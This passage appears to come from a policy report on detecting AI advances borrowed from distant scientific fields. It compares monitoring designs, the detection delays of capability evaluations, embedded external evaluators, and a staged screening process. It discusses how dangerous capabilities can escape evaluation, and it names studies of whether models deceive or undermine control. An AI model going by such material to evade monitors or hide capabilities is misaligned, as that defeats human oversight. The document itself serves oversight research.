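All the past transfers depended on people who happened to know both fields. AI systems can read the literature of both, so they might find connections sooner, including some that no person would have made.

Ding and colleagues' evidence that AI makes research more novel may be weaker than it first appears. After adjusting for field, year, team size and other factors, they found that papers using or developing AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be highly novel. They acknowledge that much of this difference may be automatic, since a paper that applies AI to biology has to cite both fields, even if choosing the program took no imagination.

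The study's other measure of novelty, whether a paper introduces a phrase that later papers reuse, is less open to this objection. AI papers were only 5.0 points more likely to do so, and papers that merely applied existing AI tools only 2.3 points. Neither measure captures researchers asking chatbots for ideas, because that rarely leaves a trace in the published paper. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AI systems can find useful connections between distant fields.

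Other research that Ding and colleagues describe suggests that AI could narrow the search. In a 2026 study, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Another study found that grant proposals written with AI help were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health but were less distinctive. Both results reflect how people have used AI so far. A company that instructed thousands of AI agents to search unfamiliar literatures might get quite different results.

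AI companies are already giving their models a large role in research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings from the company's own models, and people supervised the work. Leading a project can mean choosing and running experiments on familiar ideas, so the figure is better evidence of faster research than of unusual combinations of ideas.

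Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it. This is one task, and models are improving quickly, so the weakness may not last.

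AI systems could make transfers harder to detect even without inventing anything. If they cut the time from bridge to demonstration from three years to one, the warning time in the earlier example falls from two and a half years to six months. If they also find the connection inside a company, there may be no conference talk, new co-author from physics or preprint for a scan to find.

The same systems can help the scanner. If they shortened the review from six months to one, the warning time for the faster transfer would rise to 11 months. They could also search for unpublished connections, much as the company's agents would. But the company can test its best candidates on a large computer the same day, while an outsider who finds the same connection may have no way to learn whether it works.

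## Which monitoring designs does the evidence support?

People outside the AI companies have at least five ways to look for methods borrowed from distant fields. They can score papers for novelty, work backwards from known weaknesses in AI, follow people and methods as they move between fields, test borrowed methods on a small scale, or measure the AI models themselves.

| Design | What it can detect | Earliest alarm | Main cost | Main blind spot |
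|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alarm | Papers with unusual references or phrases | Day of publication | Reading false alarms | Ideas that leave no trace in the text or references |
| Bottleneck watch-list | Outside work on a problem that holds AI back | Before the bridge, in principle | Experts' time | Solutions to problems nobody listed |
| Bridge watch | Newcomers from distant fields and first uses of their methods | At the bridge | Tracking authors and searching full texts | Secret work and reinventions |
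| Small experiments | Methods whose advantage grows with size | Weeks or months after the bridge | Computing power | What the improvement could be used for |
| Model measurement | The capability itself | At the demonstration | Building tests and getting access | Everything before the demonstration |

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should do much of this monitoring themselves. They wanted officials to track research through publication counts, benchmark scores, and the amounts of data and computing power that developers use. Repeating these measurements would show which areas were changing fastest.

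Their case rests partly on the claim that the "technologies that most impact society in future will not come from nowhere." They expected such technologies to grow out of capabilities that were already attracting attention and making progress. This is reasonable for most of AI, because much of the field's measured progress came from inside it. But it is a weak basis for finding advances from distant fields, because an area with one paper has attracted no attention yet. For example, a count of papers by topic in 2015 would not have indicated that diffusion models mattered.

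### Novelty scores as a filter

An automatic alarm based only on novelty scores has the weakest support of the five designs. Even for predicting citations, which is easier than predicting danger, Uzzi and colleagues' screen has a precision of about 9 percent and a recall of about 12 percent. In AI, most high scores would go to papers that apply existing tools to other subjects.

The scores are easy to calculate, however, and a program can produce some of them on the day a paper appears. They are therefore useful for deciding what to read first, especially after another program has removed the papers that only apply AI. A scanner should also use a measure that a single distant reference can change, such as the number of journal pairs cited together for the first time.

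### Working backwards from bottlenecks

A scanner can start with the problems that hold AI back instead of with unusual papers. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose those problems. They call their warning signs canaries, after the birds miners once used to detect poisonous air.

In this method, experts first name the milestones on the way to some important event, then draw arrows to show which milestones depend on which others. The milestones that many others depend on become the canaries.

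In an invented example, experts name four milestones toward an AI system that can run a long scientific project without supervision: learning lasting lessons from a few examples, noticing its own mistakes, planning over months, and designing experiments. They judge that learning from a few examples would help with the other three, and that noticing mistakes would help with planning and designing experiments. Learning from a few examples would help with the most other milestones, so it is the best canary, or early warning sign.

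Cremer and Whittlestone contrast this with surveys in which experts predict when a milestone will arrive. A survey can show that experts disagree, but not why they disagree or what evidence would change their minds. They also criticise projects that track many indicators of progress without identifying which matter most.

To adapt the method to distant fields, an analyst would also ask who else studies each bottleneck. For example, neuroscientists study how animals keep old memories while forming new ones, and immunologists study how the body remembers an infection after one exposure. Pairing 20 bottlenecks with 15 outside fields gives 300 combinations, which an analyst could consider in 50 hours at ten minutes each. At the same rate, considering every pair of 1,000 research topics would take more than 83,000 hours.

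Some past transfers solved problems that AI researchers already recognised. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues were trying to avoid a familiar difficulty in calculating probabilities. Temporal-difference learning addressed a problem Marvin Minsky had described in 1961, that of deciding which earlier moves deserve credit for a win. A watch-list could have included both problems, although the right bottleneck is easy to identify once its solution is famous. It is less clear that anyone would have listed thermodynamics as a possible source of a solution to the first.

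Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype and offer two illustrations, so there is no record of successful warnings to judge it by. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an earlier article that suggested three canaries, or warning signs: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex questions. Chatbots have since met the last of these. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people can still argue about whether that counts as full autonomy. A usable list would define each sign precisely and state the planned response to it.

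### Following people and methods

Monitoring bridges means looking for contact between AI and a distant field, whether or not anyone has listed the problem it might solve. This could start with a program that checks the earlier publications of each new AI paper's authors and flags those who had worked mainly in a distant field. Shi and Evans's finding about authors who publish for distant audiences gives this some support.

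But many physicists who move into AI simply take up its standard methods. Author records also tend to merge people with the same name, which would look like career changes that never happened.

Searching for methods should give fewer false alarms. A scanner could take technique names from other fields' textbooks and check weekly for their first appearance in the full text of an AI paper. The 2015 diffusion paper would have been easy to catch because its title includes "Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics". Muon, which uses Newton–Schulz iteration, would have been harder. Computer vision researchers were using that technique by 2018, so a first-use alert would have come years earlier and pointed to a different paper. A second kind of alert, for known techniques applied to a new part of the training process, might have caught Muon.

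Neither approach would have caught an apparent reinvention such as backpropagation. But the evidence supports watching bridges more than the other early designs, because most well-known transfers left some trace that a program could find.

### Small experiments at several sizes

After finding a bridge between fields, a scanner could test whether the method works. It could run the test at more than one model size, because the method's advantage may grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

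In the earlier hypothetical example, the errors of the borrowed and standard methods in the two smallest tests imply a crossing at about 9,100 times the original computation. That estimate rises to about 110,000 times if the larger of those tests overstates the ratio between the two methods' errors by 2 percent, and falls to about 1,800 times if it understates the ratio by 2 percent.

That range is too wide to predict when a company will benefit, but all three estimates show the gap closing. This may be enough for a scanner deciding whether to investigate further. Repeating the tests and adding a third size would narrow the range.

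Small experiments also produce results within weeks, whereas citations take years. A good idea can still fail in these experiments if, like diffusion, it needs other improvements to work, and they provide little evidence about danger.

### Measuring the models themselves

Tests of AI models provide the most direct evidence of a dangerous capability, but they cannot detect it before it exists. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out how late detection may be.

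They assume that danger can be placed on a single scale, and that the tests can be ordered by the level of danger they detect. A model's true level is *y*ₜ, but evaluators know only the highest level at which a test has succeeded. That estimate can be too low but never too high. If *r*(*u*) is the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

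*P* = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

where the integral runs from *y*\* to *y*ₜ. With constant sensitivity *r*, this becomes 1 − *e*^(−*r*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). The table shows the result for two invented sensitivities.

| True level above the threshold | Chance of detection, *r* = 0.5 | Chance of detection, *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 4 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

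With the weaker tests, a model has to be 4.6 units past the threshold before evaluators have a 90 percent chance of noticing. If danger rises by two units a year, a model reaches that point 2.3 years after crossing the threshold. With the stronger tests, the delay is about seven months.

A borrowed method could make detection harder by causing a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the best model is at level 5, the threshold is at level 8, and evaluators have built tests only up to level 6. A new method then takes the next model straight to level 9. No test can measure above level 6, so the chance of detecting the crossing is zero, however sensitive the existing tests are. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting funding between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

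*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the most demanding tests of a capability that anyone could run in practice. To test whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators might have it guide an amateur through a harmless task that is just as difficult. Such a test is expensive, but if a model passes, there is little reason to believe it lacks the capability. Evaluators can also design cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires, since a model that fails one of these would probably fail the full test.

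All these tests work better when they are frequent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews methods of predicting human-level AI and concludes that the field lacks continuous, real-time insight into what models can do. Language models drafted most of the report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

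Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if progress accelerates. They recommend combining several imperfect indicators, including the length of tasks that AI agents can finish alone, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' views of how much AI helps them. They want systems that can detect a break in a trend as well as extrapolate it. This is the right aim for catching a sudden jump caused by a method borrowed from another field, although none of the indicators would show where the method came from.

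### What evaluators can see inside companies

Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments testing products that any customer could buy, and did not ask for privileged access to companies' systems. By late 2026, some outside evaluators had much closer access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need access inside AI companies. They used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a company may have used earlier versions internally for a long time. An evaluator who works inside the company can examine models during training and see how staff use them.

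The AI evaluator METR tried a version of this between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

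Those removals matter a great deal for detecting new methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. An unfamiliar training method from physics would fit that description. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company cannot share publicly.

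Evaluators could still warn that a model had become more dangerous without explaining how. But evaluators with access may still disagree with the company about whether a warning is due. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but think it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

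OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

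The programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible evaluators.

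Neither Apollo nor Transluce describes a search for methods from distant fields as part of its work. An evaluator inside a company might notice such a method anyway, and could do more if the agreement included asking whether the company has adopted a training method whose results don't fit its usual forecasts. The answer could go to a government body in confidence. This would help detect transfers between fields that are kept secret and so can't be found by scanning the literature, at least in companies that take part.

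### A staged design

A scanner can combine the early designs so that each paper gets a closer review only if it passes a quicker check. In an invented example, researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in a year, and ten of them introduce a method from a distant field that will eventually lead to a dangerous capability.

A program first looks for papers that develop AI methods and draw on a distant field, at 10 cents per paper. It passes 2,000 of them to experts, who spend an hour on each at a cost of $100. The experts choose 100 methods for small tests that cost $10,000 each. After the tests, they consider what each method might make possible and raise an alarm for 20 of them.

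| After this stage | Papers left | True cases left | Precision | Recall | Cost of stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 100% | None |
| Cheap filter | 2,000 | 7 | 0.35% | 70% | $10,000 |
| Expert reading | 100 | 5 | 5% | 50% | $200,000 |
| Small tests | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40% | $1,000,000 |

The whole process costs $1.21 million, or about $300,000 for each true case it finds. Without the filter, expert reading alone would cost $10 million. Testing every paper would cost $1 billion.

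Each stage improves precision but can only lower recall. Of the ten true cases, the filter loses three, the experts lose two, and the tests lose one. Nobody reviews the papers the filter drops, so even perfect experts and tests could find only seven. Perfecting only the tests would raise recall to 50 percent at most.

Loosening the filter finds more true cases, but each additional one is expensive. Suppose the filter passes 4,000 papers, including eight of the ten true cases, and the later stages pass the same shares of true and false cases as before. Experts then send about 196 methods for testing, and the total cost rises to $2.37 million. On average the process finds 4.6 true cases instead of 4, so each additional case costs about $2 million. Precision falls to about 12 percent.

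If a language model could read papers as well as the experts for $1 each, the scanner could drop the filter and cover all 100,000 for $100,000. But if the model passed the same share of unimportant papers as the experts do, it would send almost 4,800 methods for testing, which would cost $48 million. To stay within the original testing budget, it would have to reject 99.9 percent of papers while keeping the true cases.

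The stages also need to be quick. If the filter runs every week, reading takes a month and testing takes two, the alarm comes about three months after publication. For a bridge published in January 2027 and a demonstration in January 2030, that leaves two years and nine months of warning. A transfer as fast as Muon might leave five months.

Months, that is, so a scanner might have to skip the tests for methods that developers can adopt easily.

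### Estimating what the filter missed

The scanner in this example does not detect that the filter lost three true cases. Experts could check for missed cases by reading a random sample of the 98,000 papers the filter rejected.

If they read 1,000 of the 98,000, they have only about a 3 percent chance of seeing any of the three. Finding none would offer almost no reassurance because, by a standard rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 294 missed cases among the 98,000.

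A sample works much better for something more common, so the experts could count every paper that brings a method from a distant field into AI, whether or not it seems important. Suppose they find 1,200 among the 2,000 papers that passed the filter, and eight in the random sample of rejected papers. Scaling up the eight gives about 784 among all the rejected papers, so the filter's estimated recall is 1,200 / 1,984, or about 60 percent. Because eight is a small count, the true recall could reasonably be anywhere from about 44 to 78 percent.

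This check would cost another $100,000 and show which kinds of paper the filter tends to miss. It measures recall for dangerous transfers only if the filter misses them about as often as other imports. Dangerous transfers could be harder to catch, for example if the most unusual papers tend to have incomplete references. Still, the check would give a rough estimate of recall, which most past scans have lacked.

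### Who could act on an alarm?

Maillart and colleagues propose a three-layer structure for turning forecasts into decisions. In the detection layer, software ranks emerging links between concepts. In the translation layer, experts decide which links matter and whether each one is new or a strengthening of an old one. In the integration layer, officials feed the results into existing budgets, strategies and plans. The resulting written record would also make it harder for officials to say later that they could not have known.

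They have not tested this structure on real decisions. Their forecasts cover links between concepts but not later impact. Their predictions of how strong a link would become were also less accurate beyond about three years in the faster-growing fields, robotics and quantum computing. AI is growing fast too, so experts in the translation layer should be cautious about long-range forecasts of this kind.

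The integration layer may be the hardest to get right. Whittlestone and Clark warn that a government could set up a measurement body that has little connection with decision-makers. They suggest starting with small projects for a specific department that needs the answer. The first user of alarms about borrowed methods could be an organisation that tests models, such as AISI. After an alarm, it could write a test for the suspected capability before any model has it, which would fill the gap above the current frontier in Bova and colleagues' model.

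A developer could also test its next model more often instead of relying on forecasts from older ones. Software companies could look for vulnerabilities the new method might expose. Funding agencies could pay for defensive research, and the experts running the scan could repeat their small experiments at a larger scale.

The right response depends on how reliable the alarm is. If an action costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L* when the alarm is true, it is worth taking on average when precision × *L* is greater than *c*. In the example, the loss would have to exceed 286 times the cost after the cheap filter, 20 times after expert reading, and five times after the small tests. An early alarm justifies writing a new test, but not stopping a company from training a model.

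More drastic action needs evidence from the model itself. Karnofsky describes if-then commitments, in which a company promises to put certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. His six proposed triggers include greatly speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities and automating AI research. A warning from the literature would not trigger such a commitment, but it would give the company a reason to run the most demanding test early.

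Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers that would make governments revise their plans. One trigger is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led a share of its research in August 2026 that is already about half that threshold, although leading work under supervision may not count as automating it.

Someone also has to pass the findings to people who can act on them. In cybersecurity, this is done through coordinated disclosure, in which a person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. A 2024 proposal would extend this to AI capabilities with both harmful and defensive uses. Developers and independent researchers would report evidence to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before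 the capability became widely known.

The procedure suits a discovery inside a company or an evaluator's confidential finding. It fits a published paper less well because anyone can already read it. The coordinator could still withhold the judgement that the paper matters and the results of any tests.

### Could a watch-list help the wrong people?

A list of AI's bottlenecks and the outside fields that might solve them could serve as a research plan for someone who wants a dangerous capability. Results from small experiments would help that person even more, because they would show which ideas worked. A careless scan could also speed up AI companies that don't intend harm.

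Researchers describe the bottlenecks in their papers, and companies have strong commercial reasons to look for solutions, so a broad watch-list would give an experienced developer little help. The risk grows as the scan narrows its findings. In the staged example, the 20 methods that survive testing are far more useful to a competitor than the 2,000 papers that pass the filter.

Whoever does the scanning could therefore publish the method, the list of bottlenecks, and the precision and recall at each stage, but share the most promising candidates only with people who can prepare for them. However, Cremer and Whittlestone want warning signs to give the public time to debate and influence new technology, and the public could not debate candidates it had not seen. Outside experts also could not correct mistakes in the list of candidates.

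A scanner can at least make a secret list of forecasts checkable by publishing its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. When the scanner releases the list a few years later, outsiders could confirm that it was the original and score it.

### When alarms keep turning out false

The staged example has a precision of 20 percent, so 16 of its 20 alarms are false. Officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Delay makes this worse, because a true alarm raised in 2027 may not be confirmed until 2030. By then the system will have raised about 60 alarms, nearly all of which will look false or unresolved.

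In 2022 Yohei Sawada, Rin Kanai and Hitomu Kotani modelled how false alarms affect people's response to flood warnings. In their simulations, false alarms reduced trust, and fewer people prepared when the next warning came. Changes in trust mattered more in societies where floods were rare. They used a mathematical model with no data on AI, but dangerous transfers between fields are rarer than floods, so false alarms could be at least as serious a problem for AI monitoring.

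Staging is a partial answer because the people whose job is to check alarms see the most false ones. Ministers would not hear about the 1,980 papers that experts and small tests had ruled out. If AISI or a similar body can respond to the other 20 by writing new tests, ministers could hear only about the few cases that call for money or legal powers.

Users of a scanner can also get a result before 2030 if each alarm comes with a probability and a prediction that someone can check within a year, such as whether the method will still improve performance at 100 times the size of the first test. Weather forecasters keep people's attention despite many false alarms about storms, but people find out within days whether the storm came. Yearly checks would give a scanner's users some of the same feedback, although a method that works at a larger size may still turn out to be harmless.

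Reports from companies could cause a similar overload. If a law defines dangerous capabilities vaguely, companies may report every small improvement to avoid blame, and the coordinator may miss the serious cases. A narrow definition would reduce the number of reports but could exclude the unfamiliar capabilities that a method from a distant field might produce.
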